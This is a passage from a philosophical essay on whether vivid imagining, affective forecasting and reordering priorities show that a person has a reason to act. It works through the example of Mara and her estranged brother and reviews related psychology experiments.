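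Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever they would want if fully informed about all the lives open to them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that this approach is unworkable, and Rosati made similar criticisms in 1995. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. To compare all my possible first kisses, I would have to know what each would be like. But after trying one, I could no longer experience the others as someone who had never kissed anyone.

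Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises the general problem that comparing different ways of experiencing an event would require me to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. For example, a monk may love the silence of his monastery, while a drummer may find it unbearable. I might become either of them, but I could never hear the silence as both do and then decide between them.

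Full information would also change the person who had it. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. The informed self wants a hard problem to work on, but we learn very little from this about what would be good for the labourer. Information can also remove a desire. Sobel imagines a taste that people are glad to have tried once and would recommend to a friend, but never want again themselves.

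The philosopher Peter Railton therefore proposed that we ask what the informed person would want their ordinary self to want. Shemmer objects that this leaves out how the informed person should decide. Suppose the informed person has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require, and now wants his ordinary self to convert as well. The ordinary self could reasonably refuse. Shemmer suggests that such advice should at least be justifiable, in principle, to somebody the ordinary self has good reason to trust.

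These problems are worst for anyone who wants a ranking of whole lives. Williams required neither such a ranking nor full information. To show that Mara has *a* reason to call, we need to consider only one meeting with a man she grew up with, which she can probably imagine quite well. Whether she has *most* reason to call is harder to settle, because it depends on what else she would be giving up.

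### Experiences that nobody can picture beforehand

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes cannot imagine what they need to, because we can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. These experiences may also change what we care about. Her main example is having a first child. A childless woman can babysit her nephews and talk to other parents, but Paul thinks she cannot know what having a child would be like for *her*. If she imagines a sleeping baby and longs for one, she may be responding to something quite unlike the life she would have.

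The woman may still have a reason to have a child. She may want to carry on her family, and she knows roughly what children cost. Paul also suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. But if Paul is right, the woman's longing is poor evidence about the part of parenthood she cannot imagine.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who deliberately work towards a value they do not yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student does not yet love classical music and may find a symphony boring, but she suspects she is missing something and wants to learn to hear it. She cannot picture the value properly in advance, because that is part of what she is trying to learn.

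An internalist can point to the student's wish to become a music lover, which is already in her motivational set. But that wish does not seem to be her whole reason for listening. She thinks the music is worth hearing for its own sake, and if she cared only about becoming a certain kind of person, she would have missed the point of the class. Callard thinks such people act on a partial grasp of the value, and that their grasp improves as they go on. This seems true to how people come to love music. Callard's view also implies that a person may have a reason that no single act of imagining could reveal, even though years of listening would.

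Mara differs from this student because she is not trying to become someone who wants her brother back. Her situation is also more familiar than Paul's example of having a first child, because she knows her brother's voice and habits. She should remember, though, that he may have changed in the years since they last spoke.

### Whether the reason was already there

In *Humean Nature* (2017), Sinhababu argues that picturing something vividly strengthens an existing desire rather than creating a new one, and that reasoning cannot produce a desire unless it starts from another one. On this view, if Mara pictures the meeting and wants it, she must have had some such desire already, too faint to notice. Williams would then have been wrong to write that imagination creates desires. But his verdict that Mara had a reason before she imagined anything would be easier to defend, since she would only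 have discovered what she wanted.

In many cases, vivid imagining does seem to reveal a desire the person already had. A father who insists that he does not mind his daughter moving abroad may picture the airport and realise that he minds very much. Other cases are harder to describe this way. If a girl hears a cello for the first time and wants to play one, Sinhababu can say that she already wanted to make beautiful sounds. But we can find some such general desire behind almost any new one in hindsight, so the claim that nothing was added is not very informative.

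We can ask whether a reason is new without first settling whether the desire is new. Sobel says that he has no desire for pineapple now but might love it if he tasted it. If he tries it and loves it, he could naturally say that he had been missing something. He points out that people say they had a reason "all along" even when they previously had no grounds for suspecting it. Pineapple already had that flavour, and he was already a person who likes that kind of flavour, before he tasted it. If a hypnotist had instead made him crave pineapple, the craving would have had nothing to do with the taste.

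Williams assumes that imagining can reveal reasons. Probably the best defence of this assumption is that a new desire can show that someone already had a reason, if the desire is a response to what the thing is really like and the person would have responded in the same way earlier. Measuring how strongly imagining moves people would not show whether a desire meets these conditions, because a hypnotist can move people too.

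Street could still object that nearly everyone values pleasant tastes, so the fact about pineapple bears on something they already care about, whereas Mara may not value easy company with her family. On Street's account, the comfort of a meeting would then give her no reason to call. To reject this, we would have to hold that a person's settled dispositions to respond can give them reasons even when they do not yet value what they would be responding to. Williams thought so, since he included patterns of emotional reaction in a person's motivational set. The pineapple example makes this view plausible but does not prove it.

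### Four tests, and Mara's picture of the meeting

These arguments suggest four questions to ask when someone has imagined something and now wants it:

1. Is the picture accurate?
2. Has the person pictured the other side just as vividly?
3. Does the desire outlast the picture?
4. Does the person endorse the way the desire arose?

Suppose Mara pictures her brother opening the door, ten awkward minutes in his kitchen, and then the two of them laughing about their mother's driving. She finds that she would like to see him.

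The accuracy of what she imagines matters most. If her brother has become bitter and would spend the afternoon blaming her, then she wants a meeting she cannot have, much as the petrol drinker wants a gin and tonic when the bottle holds petrol, and her wish gives her no reason to call. We have stipulated that she knows all the relevant facts, so she can check the imagined meeting against them. But any imagined scene includes details no one could know, such as exactly what he will say at the door, and these invented details may be what moves her.

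She should also picture the drive home, the further calls he will expect, and the quiet Sundays she would lose. If she still wants to see him, her wish did not depend on having imagined only the first scene. If she no longer wants to, she may still have a reason to call, but a better one not to. But if her wish for company disappears entirely once she remembers what his company is like, she probably never had much of a reason to call.

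Whether her wish lasts is less decisive. If it is gone by Thursday, she may have been responding to the warmth of the scene rather than to anything about her brother. But the young smoker's fear of cancer may fade just as quickly, even though she still has a reason not to smoke, and the man's fear of dogs has lasted since he was four. So a lasting desire is only moderate evidence of a reason, and we should ask what has kept it going.

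Williams's and Rosati's views can diverge over the last question. Mara might say, "I always go soft when I think about the old days, and I take no notice of it." If she would still say this after calm reflection, Rosati's condition implies that wanting the meeting after picturing it does not show that the meeting would be good for her. Williams could still find a sound route to the call, since his formula does not require her to approve of how she was moved. But her refusal deserves some weight, because she may know from experience that her nostalgia misleads her. It deserves less if she refuses only because she is afraid of what she might feel.

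She might have another objection if someone else had supplied the scene. Suppose she learned that her adviser had considered several accurate scenes and chosen the kitchen because it was most likely to make her cry. She could reasonably feel manipulated. The scene would be no less accurate, and she might check it and decide to call anyway. But until she had checked it, her tears would be poor evidence that she had a reason to call.

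In Version B, then, Mara would want a meeting if she pictured one, but we don't know whether the picture would be accurate or whether she would have thought about the other side. If both conditions hold, Williams's view supports saying that she already has a reason to call, though perhaps not a strong one. But before Mara has pictured the meeting, anyone who tells her that she has this reason is partly predicting how she would respond.

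## What experiments show about imagining and motivation

Psychologists have run many experiments on imagining that help to show whether it gives people better-informed aims or only stronger ones, though they were not testing Williams's view. An imagined scene could make Mara long to see her brother while misleading her about him. It could also be accurate but fail to move her, or move her for only an afternoon. So we need separate evidence about how strong a motive is, how accurate the picture behind it is, and how long the motive lasts.

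### Picturing the future and waiting for a larger reward

Many people choose €5 now over €10 in two months. Psychologists call this delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer we have to wait for it. In a typical experiment, some participants imagine specific events in their own future, such as a birthday party, while others do a different task. Everyone then chooses between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later.

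Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 58 such studies with 3,882 participants. Imagining the future made people more willing to wait, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). This is a moderate effect, and it varied a good deal from study to study.

The result depends partly on what the control group was doing. If they were only resting, perhaps any detailed thinking would have made them more patient. Some researchers therefore ask the control group to recall recent events in detail, or to think about the future only in general terms. Rösch and colleagues found effects of 0.43 and 0.55 in studies with these closely matched controls, so detailed thinking alone probably doesn't explain the result. The controls are still imperfect, as Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019) point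 out in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*. "Recent" has meant anything from yesterday to twelve days ago, and remembering the past can start people thinking about the future. However, recalling the past seems to have little effect by itself. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) found that it reduced discounting on one measure but not on another in one experiment, and had no such effect in their third.

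Participants might also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and act accordingly. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily people could have guessed the purpose of each study. If such guessing explained the result, the effect should be largest in the studies whose purpose was easiest to guess, but it was 0.38 in those studies and 0.53 in the ones whose purpose was hardest to guess. This is reassuring, although the ratings were the researchers' estimates and not a record of what participants guessed. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment with 300 new participants and found the effect again. Dubois, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress in *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting*. They still describe the method as reliable, but warn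 that it may work less well for people who find it hard to imagine the future.

So imagining does change what people choose, but it is much less clear that it informs them. In most of these studies, the imagined event had nothing to do with the reward. A woman might picture her sister's wedding and then decide to wait two months for €10. She has become more patient without learning anything about what €10 will do for her. The effect size in studies of this kind was 0.39. *Mix and Match* (O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein, 2018) found with 160 participants that it did not matter whether the imagined events fell at about the same time as the reward.

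The pleasantness of the event may matter more. Rösch and colleagues found an effect of 0.52 for pleasant events, but no reliable effect for neutral or unpleasant ones. There is little evidence on unpleasant events, and *Putting prospection into practice* describes an experiment in which neutral and pleasant events did not differ significantly. But if imagining pleasant events does work best, that counts against the idea that imagining corrects people's view of the future. Most people's futures include both pleasant and unpleasant events, and someone who pictures only the pleasant ones does not see her future more accurately.

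The best evidence on the other side is that the effect rose to 0.71 when people imagined the delayed reward itself or its consequences, so perhaps picturing what we are choosing does tell us something about it. However, the studies being compared also differed in other ways, and the few experiments that compared the two kinds of imagining directly were inconclusive. More vivid scenes also had larger effects, but a scene can be vivid without being accurate.

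Becoming more patient plausibly corrects a mistake in a twenty-year-old who wants to start smoking. But we think the change is good for her because of what we already believe about smoking, and a hypnotist who put her off cigarettes would have helped her just as much. Williams did not think that everyone has reason to be prudent, so he would not have accepted the general claim that most of us are too impatient and that whatever makes us more patient therefore corrects a mistake.

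### Predicting how we will feel

When Mara pictures her brother's kitchen and thinks she would enjoy being there, she is predicting a feeling. Early research suggested that people are bad at this because they expect events to affect them more strongly and for longer than they do, an error psychologists call the impact bias. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* reports two studies, with 42 and 96 participants, in which people predicted how they would feel if others accepted or rejected their offers. They overestimated both their pleasure and their disappointment, with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.64.

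The bias is real in some settings but less general than it once seemed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) points out that people sometimes underestimate their feelings and sometimes predict them correctly. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Levine and colleagues argued that people predict their feelings *about an event* quite well, and that much of the apparent error arises because questionnaires measure their feelings in general. For example, a voter may correctly predict that she will be miserable about losing an election, yet report feeling fairly cheerful when a researcher asks how she feels in general.

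The most useful recent evidence comes from Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*. For a week, 209 adults predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, and reported their actual feelings up to nine times a day on their phones. They overestimated their good feelings by about three points and their bad ones by about six. When the researchers compared the predictions with people's own end-of-day summaries instead, the error for good feelings fell to two points and the error for bad feelings disappeared. Predictions for the whole week were less accurate, and people overestimated their bad feelings by sixteen points compared with their reports during the week.

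People were better at predicting which days would be good. When someone's forecast of good feelings was ten points higher than their usual forecast, the next day was on average two to three points better than usual. The connection was modest but consistent.

In a second study, 69 people named each morning the event they were least looking forward to that day. On a five-point scale, they expected to feel about 0.16 points worse than they did, and they underestimated their good feelings by about the same amount. If Mara dreads the telephone call itself, her dread is probably a little exaggerated. But most participants in each study were women, and both studies concerned ordinary days, so we can learn little from them about meeting a brother after years of silence.

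*Time heals all wounds?* describes one explanation for the overestimates, that extreme examples come to mind most easily. For example, when asked to imagine a family reunion, we remember the one where somebody threw a plate. *Does subjective socioeconomic status moderate the effect of basic psychological need satisfaction* describes another, that people concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will be going on. If either is right, picturing the same scene more vividly could make the forecast worse. Mara would then do better to imagine a typical visit, including the traffic on the way home.

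These results also bear on Paul's argument that people cannot imagine some experiences beforehand. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* uses a meta-analysis to compare predictions about life-changing experiences with predictions about ordinary ones, and argues that Paul was mistaken about how well people can model the life-changing ones. Paul could reply that a woman may correctly predict that motherhood will make her happy without knowing what it will be like.

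People generally seem better at predicting whether something will feel better or worse than usual than at predicting by how much. Their forecasts are therefore better evidence that they have *a* reason to do something than that they have *most* reason to do it. If Mara expects to enjoy seeing her brother, her forecast is some evidence that the meeting would be good in one respect, but much weaker evidence that the pleasure would outweigh the quiet Sundays she would lose.

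### Whether one victim moves people more than many

Writers on charity often say that a single child with a name and a face moves people more than statistics do. This could be because vividness strengthens a motive. But an appeal with a photograph also gives people information, so they might donate more because of what they have learned.

Small and Loewenstein (2003) designed the studies in *Helping a victim or helping the victim* to avoid this problem. In the laboratory, people could compensate others who had lost money. They were more willing to do so when the losers had already been picked than when the losers were about to be picked, although they knew nothing about them in either case. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already chosen the family their donation would help than when it had yet to choose. If these results hold, people can come to care more without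 learning anything new about the person they are helping.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, told some participants that people tend to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. Those who were told gave less to identified victims, but no more to statistical ones. This comes closer than most experiments to testing whether people endorse a motive once they see how it arose, and many seem not to have endorsed it.

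We can't rely on this result. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study, by Maier, Wong and Feldman in 2024. They found no advantage for identified victims, and their estimate was precise enough to exclude all but a tiny effect. Lee and Feeley's earlier meta-analysis of 22 experiments found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. These findings don't directly test Small and Loewenstein's 2003 design, in which people learned nothing about the victim, but they make the general effect look doubtful.

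*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) may help to explain why the effect seemed so obvious. In several studies, a picture or description of one child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate, even when the researchers also used mental imagery to strengthen the emotion. In another study, some people read a letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer, while others read a description of the hospital's work. The letter aroused more emotion, but its readers were less willing to donate.

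For Mara, this means that being moved by a scene is poor evidence that she would want to act on it. She might cry at the thought of her brother alone in his kitchen and still not want to call him. Williams's formula requires a route to the action itself, so an adviser who sees that a description has upset Mara has not yet found such a route.

### Imagining another person's view or asking about it

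Mara's picture of the meeting includes a guess about her brother, for instance that he is lonely or would be pleased to hear from her. She might try to improve the guess by putting herself in his place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley surveyed 336 people about this method, and about two thirds expected it to make judgments of other people more accurate.

Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments in which people read emotions from photographs, tried to spot lies, and predicted the tastes of friends and spouses. Overall, instructions to take the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). Few of the experiments showed a clear loss individually, so it is safer to conclude that the method brings no reliable gain than that it does harm. The instructions tended to make people rely less on their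 own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would answer twenty questions about their opinions. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the questions.

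| What people did first | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day as their partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the questions (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking made people more accurate, but only on the questions the couples had discussed. The people who had asked were hardly more confident than those who had only imagined, so confidence was almost no guide to accuracy. The couples had been together for ten years on average, and roughly similar familiarity might lead Mara to trust her picture of her brother.

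The comparison favours asking, because accuracy was measured against the partner's own answers. Eyal and colleagues also acknowledge that everyone in the control groups was already thinking about another person's mind. Perspective-taking might still help someone who would otherwise forget that the other person has a view.

Later work has qualified the finding but not overturned it. Erle and Funk studied a more literal kind of perspective-taking, working out how things look from where someone else is standing. In preregistered experiments, it improved people's recognition of emotions only slightly. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021) reports that people take perspectives better after feedback, which fits the view that they need new information. *Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents* (2025) still summarises the research as showing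 that perspective-taking reduces self-centred errors but does not reliably improve understanding.

If Mara imagines her brother's loneliness and wants to call, she should not treat the force of the image as evidence that he is lonely. The best way to find out is to call and ask him. Failing that, a cousin who sees him every month could tell her more than another hour of imagining. For her adviser too, being informed probably matters more than being imaginative.

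Taking someone's perspective can also make people less likely to change their minds. In three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker asked people to think of arguments for a view they opposed. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does “putting yourself in the shoes of others” reduce attitude change?* (2019), reports that people's attitudes changed less when they took the perspective of someone who held the view. They seem to have thought of arguments that suited their opponent's values better than their own. So if Mara tried to see the estrangement as her brother sees it, she might think of his reasons for reconciling and miss the ones that would have motivated her.

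### What researchers have not measured

None of these experiments tracked a motive from when someone imagined an event until after it happened. Participants who pictured the future usually chose between rewards soon afterwards, and nobody checked whether the later reward was as good as they had imagined. Moeck and colleagues compared people's predictions with their actual feelings, but did not test whether the predictions gave people new aims. The studies of giving measured a single donation or stated willingness to donate, but not whether the concern lasted.

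No study seems to have tested whether people later endorse a motive they gained by imagining something. Researchers could do this by recruiting people who have lost touch with a relative and asking half of them to picture a meeting. Those who pictured a meeting and later had one could say how closely the two matched. Six months later, all the participants could say whether they still wanted contact, and those who had pictured a meeting could say whether they were glad that doing so had moved them. Some might be glad only because the imagined scene had changed what they valued, so researchers would also need to ask participants beforehand whether they would trust a wish that arose in this way.

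## When a change of priorities shows that a person had a reason

In version C, neither new facts nor vivid imagining would change Mara's mind about calling her brother, but on reflection she would put family loyalty ahead of peace and quiet. Does that show that she has a reason to call him now?

If Mara's loyalty counts at all in favour of calling her brother, she has some reason to call even while she prefers her quiet. Reordering her priorities mainly affects whether she has *most* reason to call. But people's aims are often vague, and it may be unclear whether her loyalty extends to a brother she has not spoken to for years. If it does not, she may have no reason to call.

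### Noticing, specifying and changing

Mara might come to put loyalty first because she notices that it already matters more to her. Suppose she describes herself as someone who mostly wants to be left alone. Yet every other Sunday she drives two hours to see an aunt who never stops talking, and she once gave up a quiet flat so that a cousin could live with her. Thinking about this, she may realise that she was wrong about herself. Only her beliefs about her priorities change, so she has made a discovery, which her aunt could have made first. Her new belief might also be false, if she visits only because she feels guilty when she doesn't.

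Mara might instead work out what loyalty involves. Aurel Kolnai argued in "Deliberation is of Ends" (1962) that people deliberate about their ends as well as about how to achieve them. David Wiggins developed a similar idea in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975). Someone who wants a satisfying career usually has to decide what would count as one before looking for ways to get it. Williams's example of the entertaining evening works in the same way. Mara may always have wanted to be loyal to her family without asking what this involves. It could mean helping relatives who ask for help, or always keeping in touch with every relative. If her brother has asked for nothing, only the second meaning clearly favours calling him.

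After a friend's funeral, Mara might resolve to put her family before her own comfort from now on, giving loyalty a weight it never had for her. This may be a change for the better, but if nothing in her earlier outlook supported it, it does not show that she was wrong about her priorities the week before.

It can be hard for Mara to tell whether the funeral changed her or showed her something she already cared about. People who have changed often say that they have realised what really matters, so her feeling of having discovered something is weak evidence that she has. How she felt before the funeral would be better evidence. If she had been uneasy every Christmas about not calling her brother, loyalty probably already mattered to her. If she had enjoyed her quiet Christmases without thinking of him, the funeral more likely changed her.

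When people work out what a vague aim requires, they may partly discover the answer and partly decide it. Mara's idea of loyalty already rules out some actions, since nobody could think it loyal to sell her brother's letters to a newspaper. If every reasonable understanding of loyalty favoured the call, she would discover a reason to make it by thinking it through, but if only some do, she has to decide something that her aim left open.

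### Street's rule for conflicts

Street derives a person's reasons from that person's own judgments, so she has to say what happens when those judgments conflict. She imagines a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The woman has a fatal allergy to peanuts and does not know that the chili contains them.

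In *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker calls the woman Beth and uses her case to show why Street needs a special rule. Beth can consistently have some reason to eat the chili and some reason not to. But if she had conclusive reason to do whatever each of her judgments required, she would have conclusive reason both to eat it and not to eat it, which is impossible.

Street's rule is that a person has conclusive reason to take the necessary means to an end if doing so does not conflict with anything she more deeply judges she has reason to do. The depth of a judgment depends on how strongly she holds it and "how close to the center of her total web of normative judgments" it lies. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that a long life matters to nearly everything else Beth plans to do, whereas very little depends on this bowl of chili. Her judgment about her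 life is both stronger and more central, so she clearly has conclusive reason to leave the chili. This is also a case of factual correction, since Beth presumably would not need to rethink her priorities if someone told her about the peanuts.

Berker thinks the rule changes Street's theory considerably. Street had written about what a person's judgments entail, but entailment does not come in degrees, and a premise entails the same things however strongly someone holds it. Once the deeper judgment takes priority, we are weighing judgments against each other and not just working out what follows from them. Berker adds that the rule would need further changes to handle conflicts among three or more judgments, or between a judgment and a higher-order judgment about it.

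Greif objects to the rule with the example of a smoker called Joe, who values both his long-term health and the enjoyment of smoking. Joe concludes that he should give up cigarettes if he starts from his health, but that he need not live so long if he starts from his enjoyment, so his reasons seem to depend on where he starts. Street would have him start with whichever value he holds more strongly, because it is more truly his own.

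But Street also says that her rules only describe what it is to value something, and Greif doubts that this one does. If Joe begins with the weaker value, he still seems to be valuing something, though perhaps not very sensibly. Street wants to be able to say that he is underrating his health, which she couldn't say if he had stopped valuing altogether. Joe could settle the matter without the rule by judging for himself which value to consider first, but hardly anyone has made such a judgment, and people who haven't would have no definite reasons when their values conflict.

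Greif seems right that the rule does not follow from the concept of valuing. His argument about starting points is less convincing, because Joe does not need a starting point. He can consider health and smoking together and ask which matters more to him, as people usually do. Street would still have to explain what "matters more" means, though, and another of Greif's examples shows how hard that is. A woman who conceals that she is a lesbian may have one very strong value on one side and several weaker ones on the other, such as her religious faith and her wish not to be rejected. The concept of valuing does not settle whether the strongest value wins or the weaker ones together outweigh it.

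### Scoring Mara's priorities

Mara's case is harder than Beth's if the aim she holds more strongly is not the more central one. Suppose she guards her peace and quiet fiercely, but little else in her life depends on it. Her loyalty to her family is less insistent, but it is bound up with how she treats her friends and what she thinks she owes her late mother. Suppose also that she can be loyal only by calling and can keep her quiet only by not calling. With invented scores out of ten, the comparison might look like this:

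| How we compare the aims | Peace and quiet | Family loyalty | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength alone | 9 | 5 | Peace and quiet |
| Centrality alone | 3 | 6 | Family loyalty |
| Strength plus centrality | 12 | 11 | Peace and quiet |
| Strength times centrality | 27 | 30 | Family loyalty |

Street gives no formula for combining strength and centrality, and her account gives us no basis for choosing how to weight them, so her rule doesn't settle this case. On a weighted average, peace and quiet would come first if strength had more than about 43 per cent of the weight, and loyalty would come first if strength had less.

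The result also depends on the scales. If we scored centrality out of twenty and doubled both figures, the sums would be 15 for peace and quiet and 17 for loyalty, so loyalty would rank higher although nothing about Mara had changed. Multiplying the scores avoids that problem, but the result then depends on where the centrality scale starts. If we added two points to both original centrality scores, peace and quiet would rank higher, by 45 to 40. To trust the product, we would need a scale on which zero meant no centrality at all, and nobody has one.

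Street could fairly reply that she never meant anyone to do arithmetic, and that a rough rule is good enough for cases like Beth's. But an adviser could not use the rule to show that Mara has *most* reason to call.

Mara at least still has some reason to call. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who is worse off. She judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also the salad over the soup. She holds both judgments weakly, and neither is central to her life, so Street's rule gives no way to choose between them. Street would say that someone who knowingly contradicts herself like this has not really made either judgment. The diner then seems to have no reason to order either dish, which is hard to believe, since both are cheap and filling. Mara does not contradict herself, because she can consistently judge that loyalty and quiet both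 matter. She would be in the diner's position only if she judged that each mattered more than the other.

### What Mara could conclude and what she would conclude

Williams gave no rule for ranking a person's aims, and he thought there was often no definite answer about what someone has reason to do. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* finds two sources of this indeterminacy in his work. One is that imagination, not rules, guides deliberation. The other is that a person's motivational set can itself be indeterminate. The paper argues that even if we reject the indeterminacy that comes from imagination, the indeterminacy of desire remains.

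Better rules of deliberation might not help Mara, because there may be no fact about whether she cares more about loyalty or quiet, much as there may be no fact about whether a large hill is a mountain. The invented scores hid this possibility by giving each aim an exact value.

*An Indeterminate Conception of Practical Reasoning* (2024) defends Williams's further claim that deliberation has no sharp boundary, so there may also be no fact about whether Mara reasoned her way to her resolution after the funeral.

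Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, draws on Williams to distinguish what a person *could* conclude by sound deliberation from what they *would* conclude. His main example is Henry Wilcox in E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry's wife, Margaret, asks him to let her and her sister Helen spend one night together at a house he owns. He refuses because Helen has had a lover, although he once had a mistress himself. Henry cares about treating people decently, about his authority and about respectability, but he has never worked out how these fit together. Bagley thinks agreeing and refusing would have been equally true to Henry's values as they stood.

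Bagley compares this to improvising music. A pianist may begin with only a vague idea of what she wants to express, and each phrase she plays narrows what would fit with it. Similarly, people often respond to a situation first and then work out their values to make sense of the response. When Margaret points out that Henry has done what Helen has done, he has no answer ready. A moment later he decides that Margaret is trying to blackmail him, and he repeats his refusal.

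That looks very much like a rationalisation. Bagley replies that people rationalise when they misrepresent their reasons, and that Henry may not yet have had anything definite to misrepresent. This is possible, but any hypocrite could use the same defence. Bagley limits this defence by following the American philosopher Henry Richardson, who holds that working out a vague aim is a form of reasoning with standards such as coherence. Henry expects forgiveness for his own affair but shuts his sister-in-law out for hers. It is far from clear that a coherent version of his values would allow both.

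We need some such limit, because otherwise too much would count as something a person *could* conclude. Michael Smith describes someone who wants anything as soon as they imagine it, including a lawn with exactly 1,346,117 blades of grass. This person could come to want the lawn by imagining it, but it would be absurd to say they already have a reason to start counting blades of grass. Bagley can explain why, since no reasonable way of spelling out a realistic person's values would support such a desire.

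Relying on what a person *would* conclude causes the opposite problem, because that can depend on trivial things. Bagley notes that Henry had just quarrelled with his driver and was probably hungry. If the evening light had struck Margaret differently, he might have looked at her properly and relented. It would be silly to say that his reasons changed with the light or with his hunger. So if we stipulate that Mara would put loyalty first on reflection, we need to know whether she would do so on nearly any day or only on the day of a funeral.

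### Some reason, most reason, or a possible view

Bagley compares vague values to vague words. We can draw the line for "tall" in several reasonable places. A man of two metres is tall wherever we draw it, but whether a man of 1.80 metres is tall depends on which place we choose. Similarly, Bagley says that a consideration definitely has a certain weight for a person only if it has that weight on every acceptable way of spelling out their values.

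By this standard, assuming that adding and multiplying are both acceptable, it is neither definitely true in the scored example that Mara has most reason to call nor definitely true that she has most reason not to. She could soundly come to see loyalty as more important, or soundly decide to keep putting her quiet first.

Williams was more permissive. In a passage Bagley quotes, he says that when we advise someone that they have most reason to do something, we may mean only that they could reach that conclusion by a sound route, perhaps helped by the advice itself, and not that their motivations already give it priority. This is a realistic account of what advisers hope for, but it is too generous about when their advice is true. On this account, one friend could tell Mara that she has most reason to call, another could tell her that she has most reason not to, and both could be right. They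 cannot both be right, so "most reason" should require the sound routes to agree.

The claim that Mara has *some* reason to call needs less agreement. All four ways of comparing her aims give loyalty some weight, so she has some reason to call whichever aim comes first. But those comparisons assume that loyalty requires the call. If loyalty could just as reasonably mean helping only relatives who ask, then on one acceptable understanding she has no reason to call. Williams's formula could still be met, because it requires only one sound route. On Bagley's standard, it would be indeterminate whether she has even some reason. Bagley's answer seems better here, because an aim that may not cover her brother is a poor basis for telling Mara she has a reason to call him.

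### Which way of reflecting counts

All this depends on which ways of reflecting are acceptable. Many philosophers would ask what an ideal version of Mara would want, one who was better informed and had thought more carefully. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) objects that each person has too many ideal selves for this to give a definite answer about what they ought to do, though he thinks those who base value on a person's attitudes can solve the problem.

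For example, Mara might think about her brother during a month alone by the sea or a month in a cousin's crowded house. She could read the same letters and consider the same arguments in either place. By the sea she might decide that quiet keeps her sane, and at her cousin's she might decide that she has been lonely for years. She could reach either conclusion without making a mistake.

We cannot tell from the facts alone whether to trust Mara's calm thoughts or her grieving ones. Philosophers often recommend calm reflection, and calm probably does help with practical tasks such as tax returns, but grief might show her what her family means to her. This makes it difficult to say in advance which kind of reflection is best.

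We could ask Mara how she prefers to make decisions, and her answer deserves some weight. But she may say that she thinks best alone after a good night's sleep, and that preference could come from her love of quiet, whose importance is in question. If we let her preference settle how she should reflect, we would be favouring quiet before she started.

Asking which method Mara would approve of after ideal reflection is circular, because we would first have to know which reflection was ideal. She might recommend solitude if she had spent a month by the sea, but company if she had stayed with her cousin.

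We do not always have to choose. Mara would almost certainly not decide to burn down her brother's house, however she reflected, so we can say that doing so would be a mistake. And if she would put loyalty first even after a month alone by the sea, that is good evidence that loyalty already mattered more to her than quiet. An adviser could then correctly tell her, before she had done any of this thinking, that she has most reason to call.

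If different ways of reflecting lead her to different conclusions, more reflection may not help, because she would have to do that in some particular way too. At some point she has to decide. Her decision need not be like tossing a coin, since she can say what draws her to loyalty and can go on to live by it. But the same would be true if she chose her quiet instead. If she chooses loyalty, she will have most reason to call from then on, because she has given loyalty a priority it did not have before.

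## Telling someone they have a reason they do not feel

Mara may have a reason to call her brother, and it may still be wrong for an adviser to tell her so. The adviser may only be guessing, or may simply disapprove of estrangement. So we also need to ask what entitles someone to tell another person that they have a reason.

In his paper on blame, Williams imagined someone telling a husband who treats his wife badly that he has a reason to be nicer to her. The husband asks what the reason is, and the speaker answers that she is his wife. The husband says that he doesn't care and, when pressed, that he *really* doesn't care. If the speaker still insists that the husband has a reason, what might the speaker be doing?

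### Predicting, bluffing, criticising and hoping

The speaker may be making an optimistic internal claim, predicting that the husband would want to behave better if he thought properly about things he already cares about. Perhaps he sat up all night when his wife was ill last winter, or he hates it when his daughter goes silent at dinner. His answer that he doesn't care is evidence against the claim, but people also say that when they are angry or ashamed.

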